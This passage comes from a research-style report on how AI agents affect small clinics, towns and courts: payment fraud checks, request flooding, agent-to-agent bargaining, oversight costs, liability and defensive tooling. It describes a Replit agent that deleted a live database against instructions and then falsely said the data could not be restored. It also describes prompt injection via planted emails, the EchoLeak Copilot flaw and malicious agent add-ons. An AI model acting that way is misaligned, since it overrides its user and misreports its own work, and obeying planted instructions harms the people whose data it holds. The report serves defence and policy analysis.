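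A British version of the clinic, with its twelve employees, would be slightly too large to qualify, and a theft the size of Peterborough's would far exceed the limit. Still, charging the receiving bank half the cost gives it a reason to look for accounts that criminals are using, and agents have so far done little to make those accounts easier to get. The protection also doesn't depend on the victim having security staff.

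### Do call-backs and second approvals still work?

BIFOLD, a German institute that took part in the large phishing experiment, advises organizations to assume that personalized phishing will eventually compromise some accounts. Payment controls are useful because they can stop a theft even after an employee believes a false message.

The easiest control is to telephone the supplier before changing any bank details, using a number from an old contract or another reliable record, not one in the message. If the clinic gets ten requests a year and each call takes ten minutes, the checks take less than two hours a year. After the Peterborough theft, an IT expert said a phone call could have prevented it, according to the Monadnock Ledger-Transcript.

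Software can now copy a person's voice from recordings, and the FBI warns that criminals can use such copies to request payments. A familiar voice on an incoming call is therefore poor proof of identity. A clinic manager can still check a contractor's payment request by calling the contractor's usual number, because that call reaches the real contractor. To defeat this check, a criminal would also have to take over the phone line or put a false number in the clinic's records beforehand.

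Criminals sometimes take over a victim's phone number by moving it to another device, which is called a SIM swap. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, about one for every 25 complaints about business email compromise, and probably few of them involved a supplier's payment. The check is more likely to fail because the manager is busy and skips the call. Agents could make this worse by sending her so many false requests that spending ten minutes checking each one becomes a burden.

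Requiring a second approver forces a criminal to deceive two people only if the second person checks something independently. At the clinic, the obvious second approver is the owner, who might approve everything on her phone between patients. Fake video could also persuade several people at once. CivAI reports that in 2024 scammers used deepfakes, or AI-generated imitations of real people, to pose as executives on a video call and took $25 million from a multinational company. Having two approvers wouldn't have helped much if both had joined that call. It would be safer for the second approver to make the call-back, without relying on anything the first has seen or heard.

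A very small organization may not have a second employee available to approve payments. A board member, treasurer or outside bookkeeper could approve changes to bank details and unusually large payments, leaving routine bills to one person. Some banks will also enforce dual approval, so a hurried manager can't skip it, but the bank can't tell whether the second approver called anyone to verify the request.

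After the theft, Peterborough canceled its automated bank transfers and reviewed its procedures. It later introduced multi-factor authentication for its finance staff and department directors. This makes it harder for a criminal to take over the town's own email accounts, but it doesn't stop messages from an account imitating the school district's. Town staff would still have to call the district to verify those.

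## What can lawful requests and claims made by agents do to an institution with few lawyers?

Peterborough's staff have to deal with a lawful request even if a machine wrote it, whereas they could have deleted the fraudsters' emails if anyone had recognized them. Public bodies have to answer requests for records and consider objections to building plans, and anyone who is sued has to respond or risk losing by default. These duties were manageable partly because writing a formal letter took an evening and some confidence. A writer for Computer Weekly estimated that an AI agent could prepare and submit an appeal against a British household's council tax band for about 12p.

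Suppose a town's records clerk works 1,600 hours a year and spends five hours on each request, finding documents, removing private details and writing the reply. The clerk can answer 320 requests a year, which is enough if 300 arrive. If 600 arrive, the town needs 3,000 hours of work, and 280 requests are still waiting at the end of the year. Someone who joins the queue then will wait more than ten months. At 12p each, the 300 additional requests cost their senders £36 in total, and answering them takes the town 1,500 hours.

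Requests can also become longer. If each one takes seven hours to answer, the clerk can handle only 228, fewer than the original 300. A city can move staff from another department to help, but in a small town the clerk may also run the elections.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and seriously strains a service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots with web search as agents. In 87% of the cases it collected, the surge came mainly from models making text easy to produce, and people usually did the rest themselves. More autonomous agents could also look for grounds to complain, file the papers and follow up to get a reply.

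### What have councils counted?

Lincolnshire County Council received 1,992 freedom of information (FOI) requests in the 2025/26 financial year, 18% more than the year before, according to Castle, in *Council says AI behind increase in FOI requests*. The council missed its response target and attributed part of the increase to AI. If each took five hours, the roughly 300 additional requests would occupy another clerk almost full-time. Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, reports smaller rises of 6% at Telford & Wrekin and 7% at Merton.

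These councils' counts do not separate out requests written by AI. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, suggests only that AI "may explain" the increase many authorities saw in 2025. Staff told the regulator that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret, so the work may have grown faster than the number of requests.

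The most dramatic stories concern planning. Peters describes an AI-driven campaign that produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident in the Midlands who sent more than 500 emails about a single housing application, all apparently AI-written, including an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. These cases show what one campaign or person can do, but not how often it happens. There is even less evidence on schools. A body representing council lawyers told Peters that AI was becoming more apparent in education, but Peters gives no count.

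To look for a wider pattern, Schmitz and colleagues examined 2,288 government services in 12 countries, using a language model to search and a person to check. They kept 84 cases in which an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for a surge. Some German social courts, for example, largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, but they argue that any other explanation would require many sources to have made the same mistake independently. The sources could share a mistake, though, because officials read the same news, and a department that misses its deadlines has a reason to blame AI. Schmitz and colleagues also found that the strain so far has been moderate.

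### Who is suing without a lawyer?

American federal courts provide better data because they record whether each party has a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving self-represented people stayed near 11% for years, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The yearly number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,200 to 41,490. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, mostly in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account.

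By mid-2025, each self-represented case also generated 38% more filings, orders and other docket entries in its first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court rose 158%.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing, and in 2025 the federal government cut back its own enforcement, which left more people to sue for themselves. Growing debt fits poorly as an explanation, because people who fall behind usually get sued, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The enforcement cuts may partly explain 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in fiscal year 2024, before the change of administration.

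AI's share of the increase is harder to establish. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) searched 12,842 self-represented complaints for stylistic signs of AI, such as sentences of similar length and words that chatbots overuse. About 10% of those filed since ChatGPT's release looked AI-written, after subtracting the rate at which older complaints showed the same signs. Filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose by 55% over the same period, so the increase makes up about 35% of filings since the release. If the sample is typical, detectable AI drafting accounts for less than a third of the increase, even assuming that none of the people who used it would have sued without it. The rest may come from people who took a chatbot's advice but wrote their own complaints, or from causes unrelated to AI.

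Towns, schools and employers are common defendants in civil rights cases, and Cohen-Sasson's figures on complaints written without a standard court form may reassure them somewhat. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61% of those that looked AI-written and 54% of the others. Nearly half of the AI-looking cases ended before the defendant had formally answered, though the defendant may still have paid a lawyer to get the case dismissed.

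### When is it cheaper to pay?

A small business may rationally pay a claimant even if it has a good defense. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) lets customers sue a business if a disability keeps them from using its premises or, in many courts, its website. They can't win damages under the federal law, but a business that loses has to fix the problem and may owe the plaintiff's legal fees. According to Disability World, those fees can come to $30,000 to $80,000, and defendants typically settle for a fraction of that regardless of the merits.

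Suppose a shop would pay its lawyer $15,000 to fight a claim and has a 20% chance of losing and owing another $30,000. Fighting would cost $21,000 on average, so an $8,000 settlement would be cheaper, as it would be even if the shop were certain to win. Vu (2025), who works for Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses, warns that paying encourages more claims. But a shop that expects one claim gains little from deterring the next claimant, unlike a chain that expects fifty and can justify spending money to build a reputation for fighting them.

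The table combines Vu's figures with two other counts from the firm, one by Launey and Vu (2026) and one by Ryan in *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Filings Fall Slightly to 8,667 in 2025*.

| Federal lawsuits | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ADA Title III | 11,452 | 8,800 | 8,667 |
| Website accessibility only | 2,895 | 2,452 | 3,117 |
| All Title III, self-represented plaintiffs | not given | 1,774 | about 2,490 |

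(The last figure assumes that the rate of the first nine months of 2025 continued.)

Website lawsuits rose by 27% in 2025 but stayed below their 2022 level of 3,255. Launey and Vu attribute the rise to new plaintiffs' lawyers, who can bring these cases without their clients having to leave home. AI is a more plausible explanation for the 40% rise in self-represented lawsuits. Vu reports briefs that cite nonexistent cases and arrive faster than anyone could have typed them. But the total fell slightly, so AI may have had more effect on who sues than on how many people sue. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) count 5,006 Title III lawsuits in the first half of 2026, more than in the same months of each of the previous four years but fewer than the 6,304 in the first half of 2021.

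None of these figures include demand letters that a business settled before anyone sued. Automation should make such letters cheaper to send, but its effect on their number is unknown. The safest response for a shop is often to fix its website, which also helps customers who can't use it.

### Bargaining against a stronger agent

A small organization could also lose money in an ordinary purchase if its agent is weaker than the seller's. If the clinic and its software supplier both use agents to negotiate, the supplier will probably have the better model and will know what other clinics pay.

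*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models haggling over real cars, electronics and houses. The buyer was given the retail price and a budget, while the seller was given the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost. Every model played both roles against every other, with 50 products and five budget levels. When the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the choice of buyer changed the average discount by only 2.6 points. On a $10,000 purchase, those gaps would be $1,490 and $260.

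If real contracts work the same way, the clinic would gain little by paying for a better agent, because the supplier's choice of model matters much more. Some buying agents also exceeded their budgets or offered more than the retail price, and buying agents with large budgets gave in sooner. The clinic might get a better price by setting its agent's budget below what the clinic can afford.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and found a more even effect between buyers and sellers. Agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, and in some rounds a random half of the employees had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12 to 13% in either role. Participants rated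 deals by the two models as equally fair, so a clinic with a weaker agent might not notice that it was overpaying by 12%.

Colleagues trading snowboards and ping-pong balls bargain less hard than a software company does, and neither experiment covered long contracts or the cost of switching suppliers. A small clinic can still ask several suppliers for quotes or buy jointly with other clinics, and agents should make both easier.

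### Rights people could not afford to use

The same tools help people use rights that once required a professional. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes a service that drafts planning objections for £45. Its co-founder says it "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford a planning consultant. Slaughter and May's *AI-generated DSARs* acknowledges that AI may help people who struggled to write formal requests for their personal data, although private firms now have to answer more of these requests. Small organizations can benefit too. The clinic's manager, whose only lawyer handles leases, could use a model to draft a claim against a supplier or reply to a dubious demand.

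Some of the additional demand is also legitimate under the government's own rules. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many services budget for only some eligible people to apply. When more of them do, the service comes under strain because its budget depended on people giving up.

Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to justice. Complaints that looked AI-written cited more law but won no more often, and Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that victories by people without lawyers remain "very, very, very rare." The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42% to 36%, so the new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly the poorest. Still, if the success rate holds steady, more people will win as lawsuits increase. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has some value even to those who lose.

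This is a good argument against treating AI-written requests as abuse. But the clerk still has the same number of hours, and the people who wait ten months for an answer also have rights.

### What would each remedy cost honest users?

Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for FOI requests. But a £10 charge could deter a poor resident with a real grievance and would hardly deter a funded campaign. It would also cover only a small part of the clerk's five hours. Schmitz and colleagues expect fees and similar obstacles to work, but warn that they fall hardest on people who are poor or less comfortable with computers.

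Rules against vexatious requests work better against one resident who sends 500 emails than against 300 residents who send one each. About a third of British councils had received at least one request they considered vexatious, according to The MJ's *Councils handling nearly 500,000 FOI requests every year*. An official could also wrongly label requests vexatious to silence a persistent critic who is right.

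Identity checks let an institution limit how many requests each person sends, but they may exclude people without the right documents and frighten off an employee who wants to ask about wrongdoing at work. Peters reports that some councils are considering word limits or asking residents to explain their problem aloud. A word limit would save reading time with little effect on most people, though it could hurt someone with a complicated case. A required conversation would be hardest on people who turned to AI because they struggle to express themselves.

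Software can also help staff sort and summarize what arrives. *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a post on the British government's MHCLG Digital blog, describes a trial in which a tool summarized three planning consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. This places little burden on honest users if the summaries are accurate, but a poor summary could hide an unusual objection that deserved attention. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that later pilots still needed professional oversight. The town would also remain responsible for its own agent's mistakes.

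mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends turning private answers into public ones. The charity's website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes FOI requests and replies, so the next person with the same question may not need to ask. This costs other users almost nothing, but it can't settle an individual's tax appeal or complaint.

To answer all 600 requests without help, the clerk would have to cut the average time per request to two hours and 40 minutes. If published answers removed the need for a quarter of the requests, and software cut the time for each of the rest from five hours to three and a half, the work would take 1,575 hours, just within the clerk's working year. These savings are hypothetical, and the clerk would first have to find time to build the archive and learn to check the software's work.

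## What goes wrong when a small organization runs agents it cannot oversee?

A town clerk who uses software to clear a backlog of requests also has to check the software's work. An agent that acts without waiting for approval needs closer checking, because its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them.

Suppose a nine-person clinic, slightly smaller than the one in earlier examples, has no technician, even part-time, and pays $30 a month per employee for an agent. The manager connects it to the clinic's email, calendar and billing system. The agent answers patients' messages, moves appointments, sends invoices and issues refunds, saving the staff about 15 hours a week. The clinic and its figures are invented.

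*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) describes three ways agents create risk. Criminals use agents to attack. Criminals also attack organizations' own agents and the passwords and tools connected to them. And an organization's agents can do damage without an attacker, because their goals are vague, their powers are too broad or nobody approves what they do. Koch, an independent researcher, drew on published evidence and did not measure how common each risk is. The division is still useful because each risk needs different precautions. Installing updates promptly, for example, helps against criminals' agents but does not stop an organization's own agent from refunding the wrong patient.

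The clinic faced attacks by criminals' agents already. By connecting its own agent, it took on the other two risks as well.

### How many small organizations run agents?

Few surveys cover agents separately. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) is an exception, based on telephone interviews between February and May 2025 with 3,500 British businesses that had at least five employees. About 16% of them used AI, and 7% of those users had agentic AI, or roughly one business in 90.

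Use of AI in general has grown since then. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Among smaller businesses, 28% did. American firms reported lower overall use, between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use hardly changed over those months among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

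Firms still mostly use AI to assist people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of American firms using AI had it only help with tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) surveyed about 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries and found that 61% used AI, but fewer than one in ten combined complex and tailored systems, a category that includes agents. The survey reached firms through online platforms such as Amazon, so they probably use more technology than average. Even so, 46% had minimal security measures or none, and 21% turned to generative AI when they lacked digital skills, which might include asking a chatbot whether an agent is safe.

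British councils are using AI more widely, but mainly for simple tasks. The share of councils using no AI fell from 19% to 11% in a year, according to a Local Government Association survey reported in The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain*. Fenning's *AI in Local Government* (2026) reviewed 101 case studies and found that the most common uses were note-taking, transcription and translation.

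All these surveys probably miss some use that management never approved. DSIT's interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology, and DSIT acknowledges that its survey therefore can't provide insights into "shadow" adoption. The ONS found that 55% of employees reported using AI for work or education, well above the 35% of businesses that reported using it. The gap is only weak evidence of unapproved use, because the employee figure includes people who used AI for a course, and large businesses, which employ many people each, are more likely to have adopted AI officially.

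An organization can also acquire an agent without deciding to. Fenning warns that councils may have AI forced on them because suppliers are adding it to products the councils already own. At the clinic, a receptionist might connect a free agent to the shared mailbox to get through Monday's messages. If the clinic is American, health privacy law generally requires it to have a contract with any company that handles patient records on its behalf, but the receptionist would only have clicked "accept" on the agent's terms of use.

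### How can an email give an agent orders?

A language model receives the manager's instructions, a patient's question and the small print on an invoice all as text, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. This makes *prompt injection* possible, in which someone plants text that makes an agent act against its user's wishes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in four other countries, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software.

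At the clinic, a message might look like an ordinary appointment request but contain a passage asking the agent to forward recent invoices to another address. The receptionist might never open the message, because the agent handles these requests.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection," has pointed out that an agent is at risk of leaking data when it combines three things: access to private information, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. An agent that answers a clinic's email has all three. If it could only draft replies for someone else to send, an attacker who planted an instruction in an email would find it much harder to extract patient data.

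Filters help, but the joint guidance says only that good controls on what an agent reads can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Suppose the clinic's agent resists 99% of planted instructions. If 100 arrive in a year and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A criminal who sends one message to each of 10,000 clinics with similar agents would succeed at about 100. In Herley's terms, this attack can scale because the clinics share an agent, whereas deceiving the person at each front desk often did not.

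In June 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in its Copilot assistant. Researchers at Aim Security, who named the flaw EchoLeak, had shown that an email could make Copilot pass on private data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. It applied the fix centrally, so even customers with no technician received it.

### What else can the agent reach?

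The damage a hijacked agent can do depends mostly on its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organizations often grant these too broadly, for example by letting a calendar agent read everyone's meetings or an email assistant write to any inbox. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an organization gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account.

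Something similar could easily happen at the clinic. The manager probably connected the agent through her own login because that was quickest. The agent needs to see which appointments are free and send invoices, but her login also lets it read why each patient is coming and change the account insurers pay into. The billing log records the agent's actions under her name, so an investigator would struggle to tell them apart from her own. A separate account with fewer permissions would solve much of the problem, if the billing system offers one.

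Attackers can also get in through an agent-building tool that is left unpatched and open to the internet, as JadePuffer did. These tools often store the passwords and keys for every system an agent uses. The clinic is unlikely to build an agent itself, but a local contractor might set one up for it and 20 other clients and then forget to update the tool.

Add-ons are a problem too. In 2026 Help Net Security reported that more than 575 malicious add-ons, called "skills," for OpenClaw, a free personal agent that people run on their own computers, had delivered malware to Windows and Mac machines. That figure does not measure how many small organizations installed one. But a small office that wants its agent to do something new is likely to look for a free add-on, and it has nobody to examine the code.

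### Failures without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a small company that organizes events for software founders. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered the records. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

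The lasting loss was small, partly because Lemkin knew enough about software to try the recovery anyway. The clinic's manager might have believed the agent and started retyping patient records from paper.

Lemkin could see that his data was gone, but many mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose the clinic sends 250 invoices a week and the agent gets 1% of them wrong, for instance by charging for a longer appointment than the patient had. In 50 working weeks it would send 125 wrong invoices. If the manager checks ten random invoices against the patient records each week, she has about a 10% chance of finding an error each week, so the agent would send about 26 wrong invoices on average before she found the first. Without the check, she would have to rely on complaints from patients, who rarely report being charged too little.

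Vague goals cause mistakes that checking individual invoices won't find. The joint guidance describes an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to keep the clinic's calendar full might give a ten-minute appointment to someone who needs forty minutes.

### How many hours does oversight take?

To oversee its agents, the clinic needs a list of the agents it runs, limits on what each can do, approval for actions that are hard to reverse, logs that somebody reads, and a practiced way to stop an agent and undo its work. The table gives a rough estimate of the time this takes. The numbers are assumptions, and a clinic with more patients or a worse billing system would need more time.

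| Task | Assumed effort | Minutes per week |
|---|---|---|
| Update the list of agents and the accounts they use | 20 minutes a month | 5 |
| Review permissions and remove unneeded ones | 40 minutes a month | 10 |
| Approve refunds, deletions and changes to bank details | 15 a day, 2 minutes each | 150 |
| Read the day's log and follow up anything odd | 15 minutes a day | 75 |
| Compare ten invoices with patient records | 3 minutes each | 30 |
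| Practice stopping the agent and restoring data | 2 hours every three months | 10 |
| Total | | 280 |

Oversight takes a total of four hours and 40 minutes a week, nearly a third of the 15 hours the agent saves. At $40 an hour, that costs about $9,700 a year, three times the $3,240 subscription. The agent is still worthwhile if it really saves 15 hours, but if it saved only four, overseeing it would take the clinic more time than it saved.

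Approvals take up more than half of these hours and are also the check most likely to fail. A manager who has approved 15 requests a day for months without finding a problem will probably stop reading them. She could let the agent issue refunds below $50 on its own, up to a daily limit, and review only larger or more unusual requests. If that left three approvals a day, the weekly total would fall to two hours and 40 minutes. She should also see the billing system's record of each request, because the agent's summary may be wrong or may reflect an attacker's instructions.

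In DSIT's survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking, and only 2% reported none. But these businesses were mostly checking text, and an employee who asks for a draft letter usually reads it before sending it. When an agent handles refunds overnight, nobody has the same natural occasion to check its work.

Reading logs is hard even for specialists. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, and that agents may act faster than people can monitor them. The clinic's 15 minutes a day would be realistic only if the supplier provided a short, accurate list of what the agent had done. Someone else would also have to read the list when the manager is on vacation.

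### Who pays when the agent is wrong?

An organization is generally responsible for what its software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after traveling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

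The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, but the nine-person clinic should expect a similar ruling if its agent quotes a patient the wrong price. The airline's chatbot only answered questions, and an agent that can also issue refunds and change appointments could make its owner liable in more ways.

The clinic could try to recover its losses from the supplier, but standard terms for business software usually provide the product "as is" and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. They usually limit other liability to roughly what the customer paid in the past year, which for the clinic would be $3,240. The median small-firm loss in Verizon's study of cyber insurance claims was about $38,000, almost 12 times as much.

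Insurance may not cover the difference. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to use them, so two clinics with similar policies could have different cover. A separate cyber policy might pay for data stolen through the agent, but perhaps not for months of wrong invoices.

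The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers," the organizations that use an AI system in their work. For high-risk uses, a deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

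Under the EU AI Act, an agent that books appointments and sends invoices would probably not count as high-risk, though one that decides which emergency patients to treat first would. The Act's strictest duties would therefore not apply to many ordinary office agents, even ones that could empty a bank account. A European clinic would still have to protect patient records under data protection law.

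A nine-person clinic can negotiate almost none of this, because a supplier has little reason to pay a lawyer to revise its contract for a customer worth $3,240 a year. Nather described this lack of influence. It is worse when a supplier adds an agent to software the clinic already depends on, because refusing the agent may mean replacing the whole system.

The clinic has more power before it buys an agent than after. It can choose a product with narrow permissions, required approvals and readable logs, or refuse to connect the billing system. It could also join other clinics in asking for better terms.

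### What do governments advise, and who can follow it?

On May 1, CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance from agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes." The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), calls the 30-page document the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents.

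The guidance groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behavior, structure, and accountability. Structural risks arise when agents and tools depend on one another, so an error in one spreads to the rest. Accountability suffers when nobody can reconstruct which step caused a bad result. The agencies want organizations to treat these risks as part of ordinary cyber security, using methods they already have. This advice is sensible for a bank, but the clinic has few such methods to extend.

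The table compares some of the main recommendations with what the nine-person clinic could do.

| Recommendation | Could the clinic follow it? |
|---|---|
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Yes, but it would have to disconnect email and billing |
| Begin with few powers and add more gradually | Yes |
| Give the agent only the access it needs | Partly, if the product allows it |
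| Require human approval for high-impact acts | Yes, if someone has the time |
| Keep thorough logs and be able to reverse changes | Only as far as the supplier provides for it |
| Monitor internal steps and detect unusual behavior | No |
| Give each agent its own cryptographic identity | No, the supplier has to do it |
| Have specialists attack the agent to test it | No |

The advice on low-risk tasks matters most, and it rules out the arrangement the clinic chose. Patients' emails and bills are sensitive, so a clinic that followed the advice literally would limit its agent to jobs such as ordering stationery or updating opening hours on its website. That would be very safe but save far fewer than 15 hours, so many clinics will probably ignore the advice.

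Much of the guidance's technical advice is for developers and suppliers, but its section for organizations that operate agents also recommends regular penetration tests, several independent monitoring systems and fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action. The clinic could not do these things and would struggle to check whether its supplier did.

In the introduction, the agencies advise considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks, which would suit a small organization better. For example, an ordinary online booking form would let patients move their own appointments, and it doesn't act on instructions hidden in an email.

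### Are agents safer than overworked staff?

A fair objection is that the alternative to an agent is often a tired, overworked person. Peterborough's staff missed the misspellings in the fraudsters' emails. An agent can compare every invoice with the contract, at any hour. A hurried bookkeeper can skip the call to confirm a supplier's new bank details, but permissions can make it technically impossible for an agent to change them.

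The agent may well make fewer mistakes too. Suppose staff get 3% of the clinic's invoices wrong and the agent 1%. The agent would prevent 250 errors a year, saving $10,000 if each cost $40 to correct. Suppose the agent also adds a 2% yearly chance of a data theft that costs $150,000. That risk costs $3,000 a year on average, so the clinic still gains an average of $7,000. But the clinic has an 18% chance of at least one such theft in ten years, and a single theft would close it if it can't absorb a loss above $100,000. A hospital group with hundreds of clinics could easily accept the same odds.

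The 2% is a guess. A well-configured agent might even make theft less likely than before by catching messages that would have deceived the staff. The surveys above measure how many organizations use AI and say they check it, but none compares its errors or losses with those of the staff it assists.

Agents also tend to fail together. If 10,000 clinics use copies of one agent, the copies may all react to a deceptive email in much the same way, whereas human receptionists would react differently from one another. But the supplier can also correct all the copies at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot, which is much faster than retraining 10,000 receptionists.

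The objection is strongest for a well-configured agent, and configuring agents is the work that small organizations have the least time and skill to do. They can reduce this work by giving the agent less power. If the clinic's agent drafted replies and flagged odd invoices but could not send messages, issue refunds or delete records, the manager would have fewer permissions to get right, and a planted instruction could do less damage. But the clinic would save less time, because somebody would have to read and send every reply.

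## Do defensive agents close the gap?

Agents can also find flaws in software, write and install fixes, and watch a network for intruders. Much of this work still requires a person to check a report or restart a server. A large company employs people to do this, while a clinic or a small town depends on how much its suppliers do for it.

### Why more investment can favor defenders

The hopeful case is that software has a limited number of flaws, and defenders can use agents to find them too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled what happens as both sides invest more. In their model a system has *N* flaws. The attacker's effort turns up *A* of them and the defender's turns up *D*, in both cases at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it, so the attacker can expect to have

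min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

usable flaws. The table applies this to a system with ten flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds as many | Usable flaws if the defender finds only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.0 |

When both sides invest little, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both invest more, the defender eventually covers most of the flaws and leaves few for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. One that covers the whole border is much more than twice as useful as one that covers half, because an invader can go around half a wall.

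The right-hand column shows a defender who doesn't keep up. Its position gets steadily worse and never reaches the turning point shown in the middle column. Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organizations are defenders of this kind.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favors the defender. But AI also helps companies write more software, and Murphy and Stone take no position on whether improvements in code safety will outweigh the increase in the amount of code. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation "ambiguous." They expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

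"The defender" in this model is everyone with an interest in fixing the software, including its maker. The clinic doesn't have to search Windows for flaws, because Microsoft does. However, the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, while at the clinic the flaw stays open until someone installs the update. For the clinic, *D* is better understood as the number of flaws fixed on its own machines.

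### Which improvements arrive through suppliers?

Murphy and Stone describe four ways AI can help defenders: writing fixes faster, reviewing new code, keeping an inventory of machines and detecting intruders.

Faster fixes reach small organizations through their suppliers. Google and Meta have both used language models to write fixes for flaws that automated testing had found. But software makers were seldom slow to write fixes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and says they met its deadline for 96.9% of the serious flaws it reported. The longer delay often comes afterwards, when customers don't install the fix.

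Code review also helps customers without any work on their part. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed, and the flaw was fixed before the new version came out. The benefit grows slowly because most of the code organizations run is already written. Murphy and Stone report that AI is considerably worse at reworking old code than writing new code.

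An agent could build an inventory of the clinic's machines and programs by reading logs and network traffic, then check each newly announced flaw against it. This might have found the application that Equifax forgot. The agent could also tell the clinic's technician which warnings to ignore, for instance because the clinic never switched on the faulty feature. But somebody first has to connect the agent to the clinic's network and give it access to the logs.

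Detection needs similar local work and continuing attention. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage in the long run, since defenders control the network and can observe all of it. They also cite research by Saleh and colleagues in which models recognized attacks with high precision. But every network is different, so a network monitoring tool may need a lot of adjustment at each company, while a code review tool will need few changes because programmers everywhere use a fairly small number of languages.

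A managed service provider could reduce the cost of adapting a defensive agent by giving fifty clinics the same equipment and settings, so that it adapts the agent only once. The clinics would have to give up some of their old systems and preferences.

### What if attacks follow fixes within a day?

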